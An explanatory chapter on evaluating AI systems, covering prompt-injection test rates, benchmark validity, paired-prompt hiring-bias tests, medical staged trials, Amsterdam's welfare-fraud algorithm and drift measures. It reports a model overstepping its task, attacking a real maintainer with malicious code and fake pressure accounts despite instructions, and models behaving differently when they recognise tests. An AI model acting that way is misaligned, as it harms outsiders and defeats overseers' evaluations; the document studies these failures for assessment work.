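| Training | Snapshots of the model, and records of its training tasks | A search for cheating on the tasks |
| Release candidate, "helpful-only" version | What the model can do with its training to refuse harmful requests reduced | 29.5 and 28.5 points out of 32 on two simulated influence campaigns |
| Release candidate, final snapshot | Harmful requests, bias, honesty and ability, with some tests by outsiders | An outside tester saw the model read files beyond its test environment |
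| Product | The model with the tools and filters that customers get | No successful attack in 110 web-browsing scenarios |
| Pilot use inside the company | Monitoring of real work | Fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs showed it working around blocks or permission checks |

The product row concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that an agent will read. The attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts without safeguards and in none with them. After n independent attempts without a success, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. The ten attempts in each scenario resemble each other, so n is closer to 110 than to 1,100, which puts the limit near 2.7%. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who targeted Fable 5.1 might do better.

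In the test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second level of risk from manipulation. But the score was close to the maximum, so the test could no longer separate strong models from stronger ones, and Claude simulated the people the model tried to influence. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. That seems the right reading of the evidence, but it also means that a written pass mark needs a rule for inconclusive results.

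Results at one stage can mislead about another. In one coding test, prompt injection succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. However, filters had sent 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% rate therefore fairly describes the product under those conditions but provides almost no information about the new model.

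Some trade-offs also resemble choosing a threshold in a scoring system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate or dual-use security work and refused malicious requests least often.

All of this goes out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, ten weeks after the card. A hiring tool audited for bias once a year could run on several different models between audits.

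### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks are appealing because anybody can run them on any model and compare the results. But they can lack construct validity, as did the health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. If a benchmark called "legal reasoning" consists of law exam questions, a model could do well on it by recalling textbooks.

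*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is a systematic review of whether benchmarks measure the abilities they are meant to, covering 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The reviewers screened the proceedings and annotated each benchmark they kept. They argue that when a benchmark's tasks are only weakly linked to the claimed ability, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading and can misdirect research and policy. They offer benchmark designers a checklist, which can prompt them to state what they mean to measure but can't establish that the tasks measure it.

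To check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure, an assessor can borrow two tests from psychology. Scores should agree with scores on other benchmarks of the same ability (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on benchmarks of different abilities (discriminant validity). If, across 30 models, a legal-reasoning benchmark correlates at 0.6 with another legal-reasoning benchmark and at 0.9 with a general-knowledge quiz, it is probably measuring general knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both tests to 56 benchmarks. Newer and larger models tend to do better at everything, so most benchmarks correlate with each other to some extent, and the assessor has to look at which correlations are higher.

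Scores also depend on the conditions of the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability. It also found cheating in all of its cybersecurity ability tests. A score is hard to interpret if it is reported without the test settings or if nobody has checked for cheating.

A fixed set of attacks is a particularly weak benchmark because real attackers adapt. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran two versions of an automated attacker for Anthropic on the same 40 coding scenarios. The second version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models without their extra prompt injection filters.

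| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Someone choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 would have reached opposite conclusions from the two columns. Both attackers had practised on the test scenarios and had 200 attempts at each, so neither column is an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

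### Running the same test many times

One run per test is not enough to assess a language model, because the model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. An agent that takes hundreds of steps can reach a quite different outcome on a second run.

If something happens in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in k independent runs is

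1 − (1 − p)^k

An incident at AISI shows that a few test runs can miss harmful behaviour. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models with access to the open internet. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of these were among the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. At that rate, a tester would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour in one run of Mythos 5 and a 31% chance of missing it in five. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 13 runs, or about 30,000 for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

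Attack attempts are not always independent. On a benchmark of prompt injections from public competitions, a single attempt succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in 0.6% of cases. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 8.6% of the time, but the measured figure was 6.5%. Successes probably cluster in the scenarios where the model is weak, so further attempts elsewhere add little.

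This also means that a result can look different depending on whether a report counts attempts or scenarios. In the first coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and these successes were spread over 31 of the 40 scenarios. A report could truthfully give the success rate as 9% of attempts or 78% of scenarios. The 9% figure matters if attackers get one try, and the 78% figure matters if they can keep trying.

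Testers can save computing power by repeating each test only as many times as needed. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that repeats tests whose results are still uncertain and stops when an estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Changing only the name

In a paired-prompt test, the assessor submits the same request twice, changing only a name or another sign of group membership. The assessor doesn't need to know the right decision, because it should be the same for both versions.

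Suppose an employer submits 200 CVs to a language model, each once with a name more common among Black Americans and once with a name more common among white Americans:

| Model's decision | CVs |
|---|---|
| Interview both versions | 90 |
| Interview only the version with the Black-associated name | 22 |
| Interview only the version with the white-associated name | 8 |
| Interview neither | 80 |

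The interview rates are 56% and 49%, a gap of 7 percentage points. Only the 30 CVs with split decisions contribute to this gap. Because each CV is compared with itself, the margin of error is about 5 points. With two separate groups of 200 applicants, it would be about 10, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. The table also shows that the name changed the decision for 15% of the CVs. The gap is smaller than that because some of the changes cancel out.

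Earlier studies of this kind had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove most of the gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held when the prompt looked more like real hiring. One of their two test sets was 111 real CVs from information technology, with names changed to signal race and gender. Karvonen and Marks told each model to act as a screening agent and decide whether to interview the candidate, and added one of four warnings against bias. The realistic version of the prompt also included details such as a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some prompts included an instruction to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

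In one comparison by Karvonen and Marks, four models showed hardly any bias with a simple prompt, but all four became biased, by up to 11 percentage points, when the prompt included details about Meta. Across the whole study, which included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gaps in interview rates reached 12 points. Every gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, so an assessor looking only for harm to Black or female applicants would have missed the bias.

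Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added to anonymous CVs membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college such as Howard or a mostly white university such as Georgetown. The models' decisions again differed. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this alone doesn't prove that race was the reason.

Karvonen and Marks's repair provides better evidence. A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for inputs about each of two groups and took the difference to get a direction corresponding to race or gender. While the model was judging a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The gaps, including those that came from the colleges, typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, even though the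 directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. The repair requires access to the model's internals, which an employer who rents a commercial model doesn't have.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. When Karvonen and Marks asked for reasons before the decision, the models gave neutral-sounding ones even for decisions that depended on the group. The bias is visible only when the two versions are compared.

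The exact gaps matter less now because newer models have replaced the ones in the study. But a model that shows no bias with a bare prompt may still show bias with a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks also found that combinations of details could change the bias unpredictably, so an employer should run the pairs with the prompt it actually uses, and again whenever that prompt changes.

### Probing by experts and reading transcripts

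Most benchmarks test for failures that somebody has already thought of. In expert probing, often called red teaming, people who know a field try to make the system fail in new ways and adjust their approach based on the results. This is a good way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how common they are because the experts look where they expect trouble.

Their findings can become a quantitative test. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people write prompt injections. It selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on many models and built them into the 37-scenario benchmark used for the Fable 5 figures above. Models that contestants had attacked tend to do worse on this benchmark than other models, because people tailor attacks to their target. To keep the comparison fair, Anthropic reports results only for models that were not in the competitions.

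Transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did, show how it reached its result. In AISI's July incident, the institute's security team raised the alarm after noticing unusual data leaving its systems. The usual score for such a challenge shows only whether the agent solved it, not what else it did along the way.

An assessor can't read every transcript, so a sensible sample includes some chosen at random, all the surprising successes, and any that a search flags. AISI has released two tools for this work, Inspect Scout and Transect. Transect helps a reader follow an agent's steps and check an interpretation against the transcript.

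#### When two reviewers disagree

Reading is a judgement, so the assessor should measure whether a second reader would judge the same way. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 transcripts and flag those in which the agent overstepped its instructions:

| | Second reviewer flags | Second reviewer doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First reviewer doesn't | 5 | 85 | 90 |
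| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 transcripts, or 90%. Chance alone would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so Cohen's kappa, the measure from the example of the two recruiters, is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Of the 15 transcripts that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only five. A report based on the first reviewer alone would list ten problems, and the second reviewer would dispute half of them. The usual remedy is to discuss the ten disagreements, rewrite the instructions and try again on new transcripts. If kappa stays low, the reviewers may be using a term like "overstepped" that has no settled meaning, in which case more transcripts won't help.

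#### When a model does the grading

Developers often use a second language model to grade transcripts, because it can read thousands overnight. People grade a sample first so that the assessor can count the model's mistakes. These mistakes matter most when the behaviour being checked is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain a violation, and the model catches 90% of violations but also flags 5% of the harmless transcripts. It flags 90 violations and 495 harmless transcripts, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Counting every flag as a violation would give a rate of 5.85% instead of 1%.

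If the assessor knows the grader's error rates, they can correct the total:

(5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

But if the true false positive rate were 5.5%, the same 5.85% would imply a violation rate of about 0.4%. The accuracy of the correction therefore depends on the sample that people graded by hand. AISI has also published a statistical framework for judging model graders.

### When a model recognises the test

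All of these checks assume that a system behaves in tests as it does in use. A scoring model can't distinguish a test from real use, but a language model sometimes can. It may behave better than it would in real use if it recognises a test of its conduct, or worse if its reasoning treats the setting as a simulation in which nobody would get hurt.

The first effect could be large. Suppose that a model recognises a test in 80% of runs and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the others. The assessor would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2 × 10% = 2%, but the rate in real use would be 10% if the model never mistook it for a test.

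AISI's incident provides the most detailed recent evidence. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The model's reasoning had described the people involved as simulated, which raised the question of whether it honestly believed it was in a simulation.

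*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the institute reran the episode with a simulator in place of the internet. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation. When asked, after about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When staff also added a note with an instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

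These results are hard to explain as an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. They call their evidence on the cause indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. For an assessor, asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

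The same team then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to find out how widespread the behaviour was. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the share in which its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
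| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

The results for GPT-6 Astra are the hardest to interpret because it nearly always recognised that it was in a simulation. Its 32% attack rate may therefore be higher or lower than it would be in a real network. The attacks were still outside its instructions.

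The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor may be a great improvement, but the newer model may also be better at recognising tests. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested, and the newer Anthropic models' reasoning did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

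The two zeros at the bottom also have different meanings. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly cited the harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where the obstacles are smaller. The score alone could not have shown this difference. However, the reasoning isn't entirely reliable, because it comes from the model being tested, and Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at controlling what its reasoning contains.

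Models' recognition of tests appears to be increasing. Anthropic looks for it inside its models as well as in their written reasoning. A grader scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of recognition connect to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the published figures: 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. In the post, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how recognition affects what the models do. The 43% would matter little if recognition changed only the tone of an answer, but the rest of the assessment would be in doubt if it decided whether the model broke a rule.

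### Getting closer to real use

One response is to make tests more realistic. Realistic details exposed the hiring bias in Karvonen and Marks's study, and they can also make a test harder for a model to recognise. But when AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, partly to see what they could really do, real people became targets. The institute no longer gives agents this access as standard. A simulator is safe but easier for a model to recognise. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of the reruns because it recognised the simulation too often.

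Evaluators can also build tests from what users actually do. AISI did this with RealityTest, a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It draws on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in both text and speech. An employer could test its screener on past applications and the instructions its recruiters write, while protecting applicants' details. Such tests reflect past use, though, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models.

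Assessors can also measure how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. As with paired prompts, they run the same task in versions that differ only in how much they look like a test. If the behaviour occurs at the same rate in each version, recognition matters less. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has recognised the test, partly because some models reason as if they were in a simulation even in real use.

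Since each method has a known weakness, developers combine several. This helps most when the methods fail for different reasons. A benchmark, an automated audit and a session of expert probing can all give falsely good results if the model recognises each as a test, so three good results may provide little more evidence than one. Monitoring real work avoids that problem but depends on what the monitor can detect. Anthropic has concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate but similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

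## Trials and monitoring in live use

A model can do well on stored cases, including cases from another hospital or city, and still fail in daily work. Data may arrive late or in a different format, and staff may ignore the output or trust it too much. Careful organisations therefore introduce a system in steps. They run it without acting on its output, let a few people use it, compare it with the existing process, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Each step exposes more people to the system's mistakes, so the harmless checks should come first.

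### How medicine stages its trials

Medicine has the most developed sequence of checks. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages. The first two test the system on stored data, first from the site where it was developed and then from other sites. The table shows the other four.

| Stage | What happens | What it can newly reveal |
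|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The model scores live cases, but nobody acts on the scores | Late or missing data; cases unlike the training data; error rates on current patients |
| Pilot | A small group of staff sees and uses the output | Misunderstandings, overrides, extra work, too much trust in the output |
| Controlled comparison | Chance decides which patients get care with the tool and which get the usual care | Whether patients end up better off |
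| Monitoring | Staff use the tool routinely and track its inputs, errors and effects | Gradual change, rare harms, inequalities that build up over time |

*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzes 8,532 registered studies, uses a five-step scale that ends with systems working semi-autonomously.

#### The silent run

A silent run, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, tests a model on new cases at the site where people intend to use it, without affecting anyone's care. The developers freeze the model first so that all the results come from one version. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

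Some problems show up in live data but not in stored data. For example, a blood result dated 8:00 in a stored record appears to have been available then, even if the laboratory didn't send it until 11:00. In live use, a model that runs at 9:00 wouldn't have it. The assessor can measure how often results are missing when the model runs, how long the model takes to respond, and how many patients fall outside the range it can handle.

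Evaluators can easily hide the output of software that runs by itself. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation of chest X-ray software in Britain's National Health Service in which radiologists couldn't see the software's results. The evaluators examined the results later and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare its safety documents.

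In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery in the usual way before they could ask the chatbot questions. If they had consulted a senior doctor, they recorded whether the chatbot's advice matched the decision they had reached together. Because a chatbot needs someone to ask it questions, the staff saw its answers. This is less secure than hiding the output, since it relies on staff not reopening a decision after they read the answer.

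A silent run also measures accuracy without the effect of staff acting on the model's flags. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate under the usual care. In a silent run, its precision is 60%. If staff act on the flags and prevent 30 of those deteriorations, the measured precision falls to 30%, so the tool looks less accurate because it helped patients.

A silent trial can't show whether an AI system would help, because the system's output doesn't change what anyone does. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for a randomised trial, which costs far more.

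#### The pilot and the controlled comparison

Once staff can see an AI system's output, they may accept it without checking, a habit known as automation bias. They may also overrule it so often that it makes no difference. If doctors reject 30% of a tool's suggestions, the tool may be wrong, or the doctors may not understand what it is for. An assessor has to read cases and talk to the doctors to find out which.

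Pilots are usually too small to rule out rare harms. By the 3/n rule from the prompt-injection tests, 300 patients without a serious error are still consistent with a true rate of about 1%. A pilot also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes. If a hospital introduces a sepsis alert in April and deaths then fall, the end of the flu season might be the reason.

Random assignment keeps changes in season and staffing from being mistaken for effects of the AI tool, because those changes affect patients with and without the tool alike. Researchers sometimes assign whole hospital wards instead of individual patients, since a nurse who has used the tool for one patient may treat the next one differently even without it.

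Three reporting guidelines cover this work. DECIDE-AI is for early studies in which clinicians use the output. SPIRIT-AI is for the protocol written before a randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI is for the final report. Trial researchers should describe the tool and the inputs it needs, how it fits into clinical work, how people interact with it, and how errors and updates are handled. The guidelines make a study easier to judge, but they don't set a minimum standard for the tool's performance, so a report may comply fully even if the tool is useless.

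Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 randomised trials in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and 70 of them (81%) reported a positive main result. The share may be this high partly because weak tools are dropped before a trial and disappointing trials go unpublished. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, prospective trials support fewer than 10% of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

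There is even less evidence about the last stage. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found only 18 studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. Only some of those followed a system in live use, mostly in radiology and in rich countries.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Outside medicine, some public bodies have skipped even basic tests. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports it had never checked whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups more often. France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam did far more and let journalists see the results.

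The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse also published its figures. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests and sent back totals. The staff couldn't exactly reproduce some of their own earlier results, but the differences didn't change the overall findings.

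#### The plan and the objections

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application needs investigation. Investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It also hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

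The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Its design lets people see how each feature affects the score. A score above 0.56 marked an application as worth investigating. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the final decision.

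The city's data protection officer, an Amsterdam commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed it. After meetings that began in autumn 2021, the council called on the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, the council also objected to treating age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

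#### Bias in the first model

To test the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This was close to a silent run, except that the applications were already on file. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
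|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags on them were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, since it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

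A weakness of that measure is that two groups can score the same on it and still have different false positive rates. The table implies that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones did need investigation, according to the labels. If the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to 13.7% of the group, it would have reached its target, but the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones.

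The gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities was even wider, with the non-Western group wrongly flagged nearly twice as often. The model also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The team then measured the bias of its own caseworkers, which few developers do. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often.

#### The repair

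To remove the bias by nationality, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Take a simple version in which the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants. Investigators found 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications worth investigating. The team can give each case a weight that brings both groups to 50:

| Group | Result of the investigation | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
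|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western | Not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western | Not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the result, so features that act as proxies for it are less useful to the model.

The repair worked by the city's measure. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, also grew. The team had not tried to correct the bias against men.

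#### The pilot

The pilot took place between April and August 2023, although sources disagree on the exact months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias had reversed, with wrong flags now 22% more common among women than among men, and also more common among Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations had mostly increased, while the chance that one was justified had barely changed.

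Openresearch.amsterdam reports instead that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, that wrong flags decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The site gives no figures, so Lighthouse's account deserves more weight on performance. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in both accounts. According to Lighthouse, the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. (The joint article says instead that a human reviewed each application at the same time.) The city could have sent a random half of the applications through the old process for comparison.

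Both accounts may be right about bias. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a rate 22% higher for women. The fairness tests would then give a z value of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 2, so the city couldn't have ruled out chance. A study would need about 4,400 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, and collecting them at the pilot's pace would have taken roughly eight to fourteen months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months.

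Nobody has fully explained the failure. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers used to flag only about 7% of people. If 7% of applications needed investigation and the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants stayed the same, it would flag 27% of Dutch applicants, and about one in nine of those flags would be correct. The city could have raised the threshold, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance, a change in who applied, and labels that the city admitted were subjective could all have contributed.

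#### The decision and two readings of it

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. The city council agreed in April 2024. No pilot could have provided that certainty, because every measured gap has a margin of error. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, thinks preventing discrimination completely is almost impossible. The city could instead have set a maximum acceptable gap, or required the model to be fairer than the caseworkers the city had already measured.

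On one reading, the checks worked. Testing on old applications exposed the first bias, the pilot showed that the correction didn't work in live use, and the city stopped before putting the model into routine use. In the Dutch child-benefit scandal, by contrast, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. The city spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and learned something new about its caseworkers.

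The other reading is that the project should never have begun. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing one characteristic leaves countless combinations unchecked, such as migrant women in certain postcodes. He also questioned whether a city may use past behaviour to judge what its residents will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, asked what else the money could have paid for.

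The pilot supports the claim that staged testing can catch a bad model. It has little bearing on the Participation Council's main objection, which would apply even to an accurate and balanced model. Good test results couldn't have settled that objection, so the city should have addressed it at the design stage. The city had the facts it needed to do so in March 2022, over a year before the pilot, but its elected council heard about the project only in March 2023, when officials were about to start the trial.

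Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

### What to log and when to test again

Smart Check never reached routine use, where problems can develop more slowly. To find them, an organisation needs a record of what the system did. An employer with a hiring tool would store, for every applicant, the inputs as the model received them, the model version, the threshold, the score, the recruiter's decision and any later result. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether a sudden change came from the applicants or from a software update. The log holds personal data, so the employer also has to limit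 who can read it and for how long.

El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring extends beyond overall accuracy to workflow, fairness and users' feedback, and that it leads to action more readily when somebody has decided in advance what follows from a bad result. The employer might agree on triggers like these, with limits that suit its own risks:

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
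| Change to the system | The vendor replaces the model | Repeat the release tests before switching |
| Change of use | The employer opens a new type of job | Start again from the purpose and the data |
| Drift | Scores move beyond an agreed limit | Find out which inputs changed and check a fresh sample |
| Worse results | Precision falls below 50% | Change the threshold or suspend the tool |
| Unequal results | The impact ratio falls below 0.8 | Test for chance and read individual files |
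| Staff behaviour | Overrides double in a month | Interview recruiters |
| Incident | The tool misread somebody's CV | Search the log for similar cases |

Frequent checks, like repeated fairness tests, will sometimes raise a false alarm about a stable system. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to investigate it, unless the possible harm is serious enough to suspend the tool at once.

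### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the data, or in what the data predict. The outcome may take months to appear, as it does when an employer wants to know how new staff perform, so organisations usually watch the inputs and scores first. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The analyst divides the scores into bands. Here eᵢ is the expected share of cases in band i, usually from the period of testing, aᵢ is the actual share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. If half of the applicants used to score below 50 and half at or above it, and the shares are now 70% and 30%, the calculation is:

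| Band | Expected | Actual | Difference | ln(actual/expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.336 | 0.067 |
| 50 or above | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.17. Neither product can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so a rise in one band can't cancel a fall in another. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means the change is worth examining, and anything higher means a large shift. If the share of cases needing investigation fell from half to 7%, roughly the difference between Smart Check's training data and the caseworkers' flags, the PSI would be about 1.1.

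These limits do not depend on sample size. Even if nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m), where B is the number of bands and n and m are the sizes of the two samples. With ten bands, 100 new applicants and a very large reference sample, that is 0.09, close to the first warning level. With 10,000 new applicants it is about 0.001, so even a PSI of 0.03 would reflect a real change, though perhaps an unimportant one.

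The choice of bands also affects the index. With only two, scores could fall from 45 to 5 without changing it. If there are too many, some may be empty, and the index can't be calculated because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Analysts then merge bands.

#### Why a stable index can mislead

The PSI compares how many cases fall into each band and does not measure whether the scores are right. Suppose the hiring tool still recommends 250 of every 1,000 applicants and its scores have the same distribution as before, so the PSI is zero, but the job has changed from selling by telephone to managing online orders. Of the 250 recommended applicants, 100 now suit the job instead of 150, so precision has fallen from 60% to 40%.

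Changes can also offset each other. If scores rise for younger applicants and fall equally for older ones, the overall distribution may stay the same, so the employer should calculate the PSI for each group as well. A high PSI doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A successful recruitment drive could bring in many more suitable people, and the tool might score them all correctly. The employer needs new cases with known outcomes to check whether the tool is still accurate.

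### When rejected applicants have no outcome

Those outcomes are often missing for the people the system turned down. An employer learns how well the applicants it hired do the job, and a bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but neither learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

The employer can calculate the hiring tool's precision from the 250 people it interviewed, of whom 150 were suitable. It can't calculate the true positive rate, because it doesn't know how many of the 750 others were suitable. If it retrains the model only on people it interviewed, it may never correct the model's errors about the rest. Smart Check had a similar problem from the start, because its training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate.

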